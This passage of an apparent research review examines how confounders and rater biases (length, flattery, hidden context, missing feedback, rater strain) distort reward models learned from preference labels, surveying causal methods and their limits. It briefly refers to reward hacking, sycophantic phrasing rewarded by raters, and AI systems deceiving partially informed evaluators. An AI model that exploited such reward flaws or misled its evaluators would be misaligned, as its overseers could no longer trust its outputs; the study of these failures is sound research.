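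*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues on two common corrections for length bias: balancing the lengths in the training data and giving the reward model a separate output for length. Both made scores less dependent on length, but they also lowered accuracy in predicting preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response.

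Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a wordier version of it (477 words on average), and a wrong answer about as long as the concise one. An older reward model favoured the wordy answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, picked the correct answer over the wrong one less often when the correct answer was wordy. Fein and colleagues ask only that length make no difference to the score when correctness is the same, so a long answer can still score higher for being right.

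### What the published graphs aim at

A developer must decide what a reward model should keep before using these graphs to decide what to remove. The published graphs reflect different choices about what to keep, which are sometimes unstated.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar place two unobserved rewards between the texts and the label, one for each response, representing how much the rater values that response. Any feature of a response can raise its reward, whether length, style or factual correctness. The graph therefore has no spurious path. The target is whatever raters prefer, so if they value length, a perfect reward model gives longer responses higher rewards.

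Liu and colleagues also begin with a "preference oracle" that gives the probability of each choice, but they want the reward model to ignore the artifact. If raters do reward artifacts, the target must be only the part of the oracle's preference that depends on the prompt. A developer can conveniently test for this dependence by swapping in a different prompt and seeing which preferences survive, but it isn't the same as quality. Agreement with the user depends on the prompt, since the prompt contains the user's opinion, so the reward model is supposed to keep the preference for flattery. A false statement about the boiling point of water is false whatever the prompt, so on a strict reading the reward model should ignore some factual accuracy.

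*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats the artifact as a cause of the text instead of a consequence. A spurious factor such as length influences some parts of the text and also has a direct arrow to the label, and this arrow represents the raters' bias. Length is then a common cause of the text and the label, so it is a confounder in the strict sense. This graph suits data whose creators told a language model how long its responses should be, but it is less natural where a response is long only because there was a lot to say.

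The researchers define the part of the text that length does not influence and want the reward to depend only on that part. They conclude from the graph that such a reward must be statistically independent of length, which follows only if length and that part of the text share no cause. If stronger models write responses that are both longer and better, even a reward model that measured quality perfectly would usually score the longer response higher, and so fail the independence requirement. In a footnote, they explain that the "true" target refers to what the user believes to be true, so removing length bias would leave any mistaken beliefs in place.

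Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, target quality itself. The outcome in their graph is a ground-truth reward that depends only on the query and the answer's "causal attributes", such as factuality and relevance. Spurious attributes such as formatting may be correlated with these but have no arrow to the reward. Developers don't need to identify the spurious attributes, which is an advantage when there could be many, but they do need to identify the causal ones. The researchers ask a language model to list these, so any error in the list changes the target.

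Srivastava and colleagues also assume that if someone repeated the whole process with different labellers or a different model writing the answers, the link between causal attributes and reward would stay the same, while the correlations with spurious attributes might change. Repeating the process would expose one team's habit of favouring bullet points, but not a bias that nearly all raters share, such as missing more errors in assertive prose, because that bias would be as stable as the causal link. Tastes that differ from person to person would look spurious even where a model should cater to them.

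Two other graphs end in the reward model's score, so they describe how the model uses a response's features, not how people produced the labels. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace each response to two hidden causes, the intention behind the prompt and an artifact. They assume that the artifact is independent of the prompt, which is hard to accept for length, since requests for a summary and an essay call for different lengths. They target fit with the prompt's intention, which is not the whole of quality, because their measure of that fit scored the response people preferred higher than the rejected one only about half the time.

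*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the features a reward model extracts into causal and non-causal ones, and draws the spurious path from the non-causal features to the predicted reward. But it trains the causal features to predict human labels. If raters reward length, length helps predict those labels, and nothing in them identifies it as non-causal.

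| Graph | Final node | Place of the artifact | What a perfect reward model would predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobalczyk and van der Schaar | Label | One of the features raters may value | Raters' preferences |
| Liu and colleagues | Label | A consequence of the responses | The part of raters' preferences that depends on the prompt |
| Wang and colleagues | Label | A cause of both text and label | Raters' preferences without the artifact's influence |
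| Srivastava and colleagues | Ground-truth reward | A feature with no arrow to the reward | Quality, through attributes that a language model lists |
| Lu and colleagues | Reward model's score | A cause of the response, independent of the prompt | Fit with the prompt's intention |
| Yang, Yang and colleagues | Reward model's score | A non-causal feature inside the model | Labels, from the features classed as causal |

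What raters prefer can differ widely from what is good, even when the raters are experts. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu et al., 2026) analysed 26,804 choices that more than 736 clinicians made between medical answers, which they also rated for harmlessness and accuracy. The language model that clinicians preferred most failed 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings, while the model ranked second from last in preference failed 6.8%. These two figures are weak evidence by themselves because the models did not all answer the same cases.

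Elhassan and colleagues made a more informative comparison within pairs. They tried to predict the clinicians' choices from the safety and accuracy ratings alone, and then from "surface" features alone. The surface features predicted the choices slightly better, but they included length and the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness. A complete medical answer is often better and safer, so some of what the researchers count as surface is probably quality.

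The researchers also changed the target directly by reversing the label when a clinician had preferred one answer but rated the other higher for harmlessness or accuracy. They then recalculated the ranking of the models. This was possible only because the clinicians had rated each answer as well as choosing between them, whereas most preference datasets contain only the choice.

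## When labels can reveal quality and when they cannot

A developer who has only raters' choices can work out some of what caused them if the data arose in the right way. Statisticians call a quantity **identifiable** when unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. If a quantity isn't identifiable, at least two values fit every possible label equally well, so collecting more labels of the same kind won't show which is correct.

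Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state conditions under which labels identify what raters would choose. Identifying quality is harder, because raters can prefer a response for reasons unrelated to quality. But a developer who can't predict raters' choices is unlikely to identify the part of those choices that reflects quality.

### Three conditions on the data

L(x; y, y′) is the label a rater would give if shown prompt x with responses y and y′, where 1 means choosing y and 0 means choosing y′. Every rater has this **potential outcome** for every pair, including pairs they will never see. A reward model has to predict the average potential outcome over all raters, but the data contain only labels from raters who saw the pair. By Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's first proposition, the average of those labels equals the average over all raters if consistency, no unobserved confounding, and overlap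 hold.

**Consistency** means that the recorded label is the rater's potential outcome for the pair they saw. It fails when "seeing the pair" covers several experiences. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, took 100 prompts from PRISM and had one group read the two responses to each prompt while another group listened to them as synthetic speech. About nine people in each group rated each response. The groups' average ratings favoured the same response for 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would give.

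Some of this disagreement is noise, since an average of nine ratings is imprecise, and the groups agreed more often when both had a clear favourite. But a statistical model fitted the ratings significantly better when the effect of listening could vary from prompt to prompt. Both groups also gave higher ratings to whichever response came second. If a dataset mixes formats or always shows one model's response second, the same two texts have more than one potential label. *The Confounder Trap* (2026), on estimating the effects of text, assumes there are no such "hidden versions of treatment".

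**No unobserved confounding** means that the pair a rater sees is unrelated to how they would judge it. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like them. Most labels on jargon-filled answers then come from experts, so a reward model learns to predict that people in general like jargon. Assigning prompts to raters at random would prevent this.

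**Overlap** means that every prompt and pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data.

The proof starts from the assumption that which raters see a pair is unrelated to how they would judge it. The raters who saw the pair therefore have the same average potential outcome as everyone else. Overlap guarantees that such raters exist, and consistency means that their recorded labels are their potential outcomes. The Bradley-Terry model then converts this average into a reward gap.

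### Overlap for language

A 200-word response almost never appears twice, so no dataset comes close to containing every pair of texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply the overlap condition to features instead of texts. They assume that a limited set of features captures everything about a text that affects its reward, which they call **latent sufficiency**. Some features, such as topic, depend only on the prompt, while others, such as correctness and length, also depend on the response. **Latent overlap** then requires every combination of these features to occur, but not every text.

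Their second proposition assumes these two conditions instead of overlap in texts. Under them, the average potential outcome for a new pair equals the average label among all pairs with the same features. Labels for a pair of responses about cleaning a coffee machine can therefore be evidence about a pair on descaling a kettle, as long as the two pairs match on every feature that raters care about.

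Latent sufficiency fails when a feature is missing from the set. Suppose the set contains completeness and length, but raters also enjoy jokes, and longer responses contain more of them. The model's estimate of the effect of length will then include the effect of the jokes. Experiments also need this assumption, because researchers can usually randomise only which text a person reads, but they want to measure the effect of a feature inside it (*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, 2018).

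Latent overlap fails when two features always occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that prompts about work tend to get formal answers, and that complete answers are rarely succinct. If the data contains no answer that is both complete and short, we can't learn from the labels how raters would judge one.

Adjusting for the whole text, so that no feature is missed, fails because it leaves nothing to compare. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) explains this with the effect of a polite or rude email on how quickly the recipient replies. Tone is part of the text, so two emails with identical text can't differ in tone. Likewise, two identical responses can't differ in length.

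Gui and Veitch reduce each email to two numbers, its predicted reply time if polite and if rude. Emails with the same two predictions may still differ in tone, and comparing them gives the effect of politeness. If the predictions are accurate, they can also check in the data whether enough such emails exist. A developer studying response length faces the same trade-off, because adjusting for too few features leaves out a confounder and adjusting for too many leaves no two responses that match on everything except length.

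### Truthfulness and instruction-following

Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, but a strong correlation already causes trouble. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses with scores from 0 to 5 on several criteria. They computed each label from two of these scores:

reward = ¼ · truthfulness + ¾ · instruction-following

The response with the higher reward was labeled as preferred, and a coin toss settled ties. The researchers then selected 15,000 pairs for each training set so that the difference in truthfulness between the two responses had a chosen correlation with the difference in instruction-following. They trained the reward models on only the texts and the labels. One test set had the same correlation as the training set. The other contained only pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better,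 which gave a correlation of −0.8.

| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, reversed correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |
| Conflicts in training, in theory | 50% | 40% | 30% | 14% |

The last row explains the other two. If one response leads on both features, any positive weights predict the right winner, so the pair gives no information about how much each feature counts. Only conflicts, where each response leads on one feature, give that information. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that, for normally distributed scores, the share of conflicts is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the two features. At a correlation of 0.9, a training set of 15,000 pairs contains only about 2,150 conflicts.

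A developer who tested only on similar data would hardly notice a problem, because accuracy there falls by less than two points, compared with almost seven on the conflicts. Even when the training data have no correlation, accuracy is 4.8 points lower on conflicts, probably because the rewards of two responses are closer together when each response has one advantage. A correlation of 0.9 roughly doubles this gap, to 9.8 points.

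In the full UltraFeedback dataset, truthfulness and instruction-following have a correlation of 0.63, so the 0.6 column is close to what a developer would see in practice. However, this experiment had no raters and no artifact. Both features were meant to count, and the reward model still did not reliably separate their contributions.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this a statistical problem rather than a failure of identifiability, since unlimited data would solve it. By the formula, about 52,000 pairs at a correlation of 0.9 contain as many conflicts as 15,000 pairs at zero. When the correlation is perfect, no number of pairs is enough. If the better response in the earlier worked example were always the longer one, it would win with log-odds of 1.5, and weights of 1.0 for quality and 0.5 for length would fit the labels exactly as well as weights of 0 and 1.5.

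### Recovering features when the artifact is known

The second proposition takes the features as given, but a reward model has to find them in the text. The model could store accuracy and length as separate numbers, or store two mixtures of them, and describe the same texts equally well. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove two theorems about when a model can still separate the artifact from the other features.

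In the first theorem the developer can measure the artifact, for example by counting words or checking for a phrase. Call this measurement S. The hidden features of a text fall into two groups, those that are statistically independent of S and those that are not. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

- Each text corresponds to exactly one set of feature values, so nothing about the features gets lost in the writing.
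- The features related to S vary enough with it. Any event that depends on these features must be more likely at one value of S than at some other value.

The second assumption can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose long responses have more words and more bullet points than short ones, in the same proportion. The number of words per bullet point then has the same distribution in long and short responses, even though both counts increase with length. So the theorem can't guarantee that an encoder will put this ratio in the right group.

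Under these assumptions, if a model matches the joint distribution of texts and S while keeping one block of its features independent of S, that block contains all the information in the independent group and none from the other group. The model may store this information in a different form, such as accuracy on a stretched scale. Ng and colleagues argue by contradiction. If the block depended on a feature related to S, the probability of some event involving the block would change with S. But the block is independent of S, so its distribution must be the same at every value of S.

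This theorem does not use the labels. It separates what is independent of the artifact from what is not, and quality may not be independent of it. If better responses tend to be longer, a reward model trained only on the independent block loses at least part of quality. The independence requirement that Wang and colleagues derived from their graph has the same problem.

### The method and its results

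Ng and colleagues turn the first theorem into a method, CARD. An encoder built on the language model BERT converts each text into two blocks of numbers, z_C for the independent features and z_S for the rest. A decoder built on GPT-2 tries to rebuild the text from both. Training minimises

reconstruction error + β · KL(q(z | text) ‖ p(z | S)) + λ · HSIC(z_C, S)

The reconstruction error forces the blocks to keep the information in the text. The KL term pulls the encoder's output q towards a distribution p that lets z_S, but not z_C, vary with the artifact. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly z_C depends on the artifact. In theory, the first two terms would be enough with unlimited data, but HSIC helped in practice. The researchers then discard z_S and train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on z_C.

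The first test of the method used artificial data with known features. The recovered features and the true ones predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect.

They then tested it on flattery. Each prompt contained a question and the user's guess at the answer, and the preferred response was always the correct one. In the training data, the researchers added "Yes, you are right" to the start of 80% of the correct responses when the user had guessed correctly, and to the start of 20% of the wrong responses when the user had guessed wrongly. The phrase therefore predicted correctness in training, and they weakened that link to varying degrees in the test sets.

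In another experiment, the reward model had to judge shoe reviews as positive or negative. In training, the positive reviews were about colour and the negative ones about size. The test sets changed this pairing step by step, up to a complete reversal. The table shows each method's accuracy on its worst test set.

| | Flattering phrase | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.47 | 0.31 |
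| Wang and colleagues' method | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

CARD did best in both experiments, though 0.63 is not far above guessing. In the flattery experiment, its accuracy stayed within 0.05 of the accuracy of a reward model trained without the inserted phrase, while the ordinary model's accuracy was sometimes more than 0.15 away.

It's less clear that separating the blocks produced these gains. On the shoe reviews, Ng and colleagues also trained a reward model on both blocks together, and its worst accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary model. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new encoding, and discarding z_S added only 0.05. Discarding z_S had a larger effect on a separate measure of reliance on colour and size, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

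The theorem also doesn't guarantee that correctness can be recovered in the flattery experiment, because correctness is correlated with the phrase in the training data and so isn't independent of the artifact. CARD may have kept enough information about correctness because its separation was imperfect.

### Using raters with different habits

The second theorem does without a measured artifact and relies on differences between raters. Suppose one rater rewards correctness, completeness and length, and another rewards correctness, completeness and flattery. They share only correctness and completeness. Ng and colleagues prove that the information in the features that all raters share is recoverable under these assumptions:

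- Each rater's reward is a weighted sum of features plus independent noise, and the distribution of the rewards reveals that sum.
- The texts vary in as many independent directions as there are features.
- The raters' weights do too, so there must be at least as many raters with different priorities as there are features.
- Among raters who use the same features, the weights vary freely enough that they don't cancel out by coincidence.

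The proof requires an encoding in which each rater's reward depends on no more features than it really does. Mixing length into every number would make the second rater's reward appear to depend on length, so this requirement favours keeping length separate. The proof also uses the true number of shared features to limit how many the raters can share in the learned encoding, but a developer wouldn't know that number.

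The theorem assumes that each rater's reward is observed with noise, but an ordinary preference label records only which of two rewards was higher. An extension to pairwise choices seems plausible, but Ng and colleagues don't prove one, and their experiments test only the case with a known artifact. The developer must also know which rater gave each label. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that datasets don't reliably include rater identities.

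Ng and colleagues state in a corollary that shared features are quality features only if two further conditions hold. Every rater must use every quality feature, and no artifact may influence all raters.

Adding raters makes one condition easier to meet and the other harder. One rater who doesn't care about length is enough to remove it from the shared features, but one who never checks facts removes factual accuracy too. Losing accuracy this way is a serious risk, because Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed many factual errors. Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of raters in one dataset preferred paragraphs to bullet points, which suggests that list formatting, at least, would drop out.

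### A heuristic that every rater shares

If every rater rewards an artifact, it remains among the shared features, and Ng and colleagues acknowledge that it would be indistinguishable from a true cause of preference. The reason doesn't depend on their method. Suppose all raters choose according to

score = quality + 0.5 · length

where length is 1 for the longer response and 0 for the shorter one. Now suppose instead that raters make no mistakes and that length really is part of quality, with the same weight. The scores are identical for every pair of responses, so the probability of every label is identical too. No set of labels can favour one account over the other.

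This holds even with perfect overlap and a randomised experiment. Padding responses at random would reveal the 0.5, but not whether raters are right to care about length.

Adding raters doesn't remove the bias either. If two responses are equally good, the longer one wins 62% of votes under this formula. Going from 100 votes to 10,000 cuts the standard error from about 5 percentage points to about 0.5, but the result still converges on 62% instead of the 50% that unbiased votes would give. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that independent errors centred on zero average out, while a persistent shift in one direction remains. They hypothesise that raters' judgment changes under stress and propose ways to test this, but haven't yet measured it.

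Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove more broadly that even perfect knowledge of what someone does in every situation leaves what they want completely open. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

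Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't reveal their preferences, because the simplest explanations are absurd. For example, the person might be perfectly rational and want exactly what they do, or they might want nothing and just act that way. A realistic account with particular biases takes longer to describe. They present this argument as semi-formal, because the length of a description depends on the language used. They conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply.

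They study a person acting in an environment, not a rater comparing texts, but the same problem arises with preference labels. The simplest explanation of a set of labels is that raters reward only quality, and ordinary reward model training is in effect based on that explanation.

The same problem arises when researchers combine scores from several AI judges. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) look for hidden factors that explain why judges' scores rise and fall together. Under their assumptions, the factors can be separated mathematically, but the mathematics can't identify which one is quality. For numerical scores, they usually treat the factor that explains the most shared variation as quality, on the grounds that biases tend to be weaker or limited to some judges. If all the judges strongly prefer long answers, this rule could pick length instead.

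The rule worked well on their benchmarks. CARE had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores, and on UltraFeedback its error was 26.8% below that of a majority vote and 9% below that of a simple average. But benchmarks such as Chatbot Arena use human votes as the right answer, so high accuracy there can't rule out a bias that the judges share with the voters. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to find the quality factor instead, which would help only if those ratings were free of the same bias.

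### Information from outside the labels

Asking raters a different kind of question can reveal information that more answers to the original question can't. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that choices between two options are not enough to learn how a population's tastes are correlated, such as whether people who like one response also tend to like another. Asking people to pick the best of three is enough. This helps with personalisation, but it doesn't remove the shared heuristic, because a rater who favours length can also favour it among three responses.

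Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend generating pairs that differ in a single feature, which improves overlap, and asking raters to explain their choices. An explanation such as "it covered more of the steps" suggests that the rater preferred the longer response because of its content. But explanations can't reveal a habit the rater is unaware of. A rater who trusts a false claim because of its confident tone will probably say the response was accurate.

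Another possibility is to ask raters what they expect others to choose. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes selecting the answer that is more popular than people predict. Suppose 60% of raters pick a confident false answer over a correct one. The misled raters expect nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who know the facts expect many others to be misled, so the average prediction for the false answer might be 75%. The correct answer then gets 40% of the votes against a predicted 25%, so the method selects it.

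According to MIT News, this method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting on questions that ranged from state capitals to dermatologists' diagnoses. It relies on an informed minority who expect others to answer wrongly. If a wrong answer sounds confident enough to persuade every rater, nobody predicts that others will be misled, and the method cannot detect the error.

A developer could also model what raters believe. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies people who see only part of what an AI system did and judge it by what they think happened. A learning system could in principle account for their false beliefs, but only if it knew exactly how they form beliefs from what they see. Even then, some ambiguity about the true reward may remain. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines this ambiguity as what is still undetermined about the reward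 once the feedback is fully known. The ambiguity depends only on how people form their beliefs, so more feedback of the same kind can't reduce it.

The most direct remedy is to have experts check some of the responses. If they find two responses equally good, and raters still choose the longer one 62% of the time, the whole excess over 50% is length bias. In the formula above, that excess corresponds to the weight of 0.5, which the developer could subtract from the scores of other pairs. The correction is accurate only if the experts do not share the raters' bias, and only for pairs where raters reward length as strongly as they did on the checked pairs.

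## Confounders that come from the rater

A developer who suspects a length bias can count words, but other influences on a label can't be detected in the text because they come from the rater. These include what raters know, what they want from an answer, whether they respond at all, and perhaps how much strain they are under that day.

### Users who judge their own prompts

On Chatbot Arena, the person who writes a prompt also judges the responses to it. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example of medical experts who like jargon, expertise therefore affects both the prompt and the reward:

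expertise → prompt → responses → reward → label
expertise → reward

Expertise is a confounder in the strict sense because it affects both which prompts users write and which answers they reward (prompt ← expertise → reward). Suppose experts make up 20% of users but write 90% of the prompts about rare diseases, and that 80% of experts and 30% of other users choose a technical answer over a plain one. The technical answer then wins 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of the recorded comparisons. If the developer showed the same pairs to randomly chosen users, it would win 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%.

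The 75% figure correctly predicts what readers of answers about rare diseases will prefer, as long as experts keep writing nearly all the prompts on that topic. It is misleading when the readers change, for example when patients start asking the same questions, or when the reward model applies the preference for jargon to prompts that other people write.

A user's objective can confound the labels in the same way. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF by varying ρ, the probability that the objective matches the type of prompt. At ρ = 0.5, the objective is independent of the prompt type. At ρ = 1.0, replies to dangerous requests are always judged on harmlessness and replies to ordinary requests on helpfulness. The hard test is a mismatched case, such as judging how helpful a reply to a dangerous request is.

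They compared three reward models:

- The base model has a single ordinary output.
- The multihead model computes one set of features from the text and has a separate output for each objective.
- The adversarial model also trains a second network to guess the objective from those features, and trains the features to make it guess wrong.

When prompt type and objective coincided completely, all three failed on mismatched cases. The helpfulness output had never received a label for a dangerous request, and no architecture can supply the missing labels. Adversarial training also cannot remove information about the objective from the features without removing information about whether the request is dangerous. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar find that designs based on causal ideas can make reward models more robust, but these designs need at least some mismatched cases to learn from.

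### Hidden context and the Borda count

Developers often don't record who gave a label or what that person was trying to judge. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information **hidden context**, meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. Hidden context need not be a confounder. Even if raters see prompts at random, a reward model that gives each response a single score for all raters has to combine their different preferences.

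Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and find the information a small nuisance, losing 1 unit of benefit each, while the other 20% gain 10 units each. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But the labels record only which option each person preferred, not by how much, so 80% of them go against mentioning it and the fitted reward gap is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4.

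Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their **Borda count**, the average probability that a response beats another one. With more than two responses, majority opinion therefore doesn't determine the scores. When the loss is at its minimum, each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins, so a response that wins more often needs a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each response any score.

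Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A to B. If the developer drops C from the dataset, A gets the highest reward, even though no rater has changed their mind. The scores therefore depend partly on which other responses the developer included. Raters who understood this could also exploit it. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

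The ranking matches average benefit when hidden context acts like independent and identically distributed noise across responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from pairwise choices alone, however many there are.

They propose that a reward model should predict a spread of scores for each response instead of one number. In one version, the model gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the chance that response a beats response b is

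Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread pulls the prediction towards 50%, so the model can use it to represent disagreement. Another version, the categorical model, gives a probability to each of several fixed scores.

HH-RLHF could serve as a test because it mixes two objectives. The jailbreak rate in the table is how often the reward model preferred the harmful response to the safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot.

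| Labels used | Score used | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Ordinary | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | Ordinary | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Categorical, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Categorical, lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each response by the low end of its predicted spread, which penalises responses that score well on one objective and badly on the other. Predicting the spread did not help by itself. This cautious rule suits safety better than it suits the Pell Grant example, where low scores from the majority would count against information that the minority needs.

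The researchers also measured how much of the variation in scores the text explained. In the version with a mean and standard deviation, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture. A drop of that size is a useful sign that something is missing from the data, though it doesn't identify what. A habit that all raters share wouldn't produce such a drop, because it causes no disagreement.

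### Who chooses to give feedback

Paid raters judge whatever they are given, but chatbot users decide whether to click, copy or upvote. In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues propose learning reward models from these user actions as a cheaper alternative to paid annotation. They call this observational reward modeling. The feedback can be wrong, as when someone taps the wrong button, and the users who give it may differ from those who don't.

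*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained to predict whether a user of its Meta AI chatbot would give a response a heart, the "Love Reaction". The model became biased against safe responses. Filtering the training data with a small safety classifier barely reduced the bias, so the researchers used a separate safety reward to counteract it. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) reports that users of a system that suggested follow-up questions tended to click the first suggestion, so their clicks partly reflected its position.

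**Wrong labels.** Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, model errors in judgments of single responses with two rates. Let μ be the chance that a good response gets a negative label, and ν the chance that a bad one gets a positive label. Then

share of positive labels = (1 − μ − ν) · true share + ν

Suppose 40% of the labels are positive. With μ = 0.3 and ν = 0.1, the true share is (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.6 = 50%. With μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.3, it is (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 20%. The noisy labels fit both pairs of error rates equally well, so the method needs a small set of clean labels.

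If the rates are known, a corrected loss cancels the errors on average. Write ℓ₁ for the ordinary loss when the label is positive and ℓ₀ for the loss when it is negative. A positive label then contributes

((1 − ν) · ℓ₁ − μ · ℓ₀) / (1 − μ − ν)

and a negative label contributes the same expression with the roles reversed. Pan and colleagues let the two rates differ from one response to another, since a broken instruction is easier to judge than a choice between practical help and sympathy. A small network guesses the rates and uses them to undo the errors in the noisy labels. Training adjusts the guesses until the repaired labels, together with their texts, resemble the clean set as closely as possible.

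**Missing labels.** Suppose half of 100 users are satisfied, but only 10% of the satisfied users vote, compared with 30% of the dissatisfied. The developer sees 5 upvotes and 15 downvotes, an approval rate of 25%. The standard correction, inverse propensity weighting, divides each vote by its probability of being cast. If the developer knows those probabilities, this recovers the true counts of 5 / 0.1 = 50 satisfied users and 15 / 0.3 = 50 dissatisfied users.

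Copying is harder to interpret because there is no negative vote. Someone who doesn't copy a response may dislike it, or may like it but have no use for a copy. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that users copy a response only when they are both satisfied and inclined to act. If 70% of users are satisfied and 30% are inclined to act, independently of each other, 21% copy the response. The 79% who don't copy it include the 49% of all users who are satisfied but not inclined to act. A reward model that treats every missing copy as a complaint would therefore be wrong about 62% of the users who don't copy.

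Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one estimator of satisfaction and another of the inclination to act. It uses the current estimates to divide each missing copy among the possible explanations, updates the estimators and repeats. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if this division is correct. This condition is hard to meet because copies depend on the product of the two probabilities. Since 0.7 × 0.3 equals 0.3 × 0.7, the copies alone can't determine which estimator represents satisfaction.

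Both groups tested their methods on public datasets of rated responses. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions of the true ratings, 0 for predictions no better than the average rating, and negative for worse ones. The two experiments used different simulations, so only rows from the same experiment can be compared.

| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, no correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
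| Wrong labels, CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Missing copies, no correction | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Missing copies, inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Missing copies, ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Much of CleanRM's gain came from letting error rates vary across responses. With one error rate for all responses, its R² on HelpSteer was only 0.10. Inverse propensity weighting did poorly on copies because it required the researchers to treat missing copies as negative labels.

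These results are good, but both experiments used simulated feedback. Pan and colleagues flipped the labels themselves, and their clean set was 5% of the original training data. If the original ratings favour long responses, so does the clean set. Wang and colleagues made a user's chance of acting depend on the true rating. In their motivating example, however, people copy answers to factual questions more often than chat, whether or not they are satisfied. Neither experiment shows how well the corrections would work on real users' choices.

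### The rater's state

Raters might also judge differently after hours of reading about violence or self-harm. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained strain leads raters to prefer responses that immediately comfort and validate people and delay any advice. This is still a hypothesis, and the effect has not been measured. Most of the evidence of strain they cite comes from content moderators rather than people who compare chatbot responses.

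Their model shows how such an effect could survive averaging. Let p₀ be the usual probability of choosing the comforting response, f the fraction of labels that raters give under strain, and δ the change in probability that strain causes. The average probability is then

p₀ + f · δ

If strain affects 20% of labels and raises the preference probability for those labels by 15 percentage points, the average probability rises by 3 points. If p₀ is 50%, this increases the fitted reward gap by about 0.12. Collecting more labels doesn't remove the shift, just as it doesn't remove the bias from a shared preference for length.

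Raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same distressing prompts may also be under strain at the same time. If raters are in equal groups of n and their judgments have correlation c within each group, the effective number of independent labels is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1) · c. With 1,000 raters who give one label each, groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9 and the effective number is about 48.

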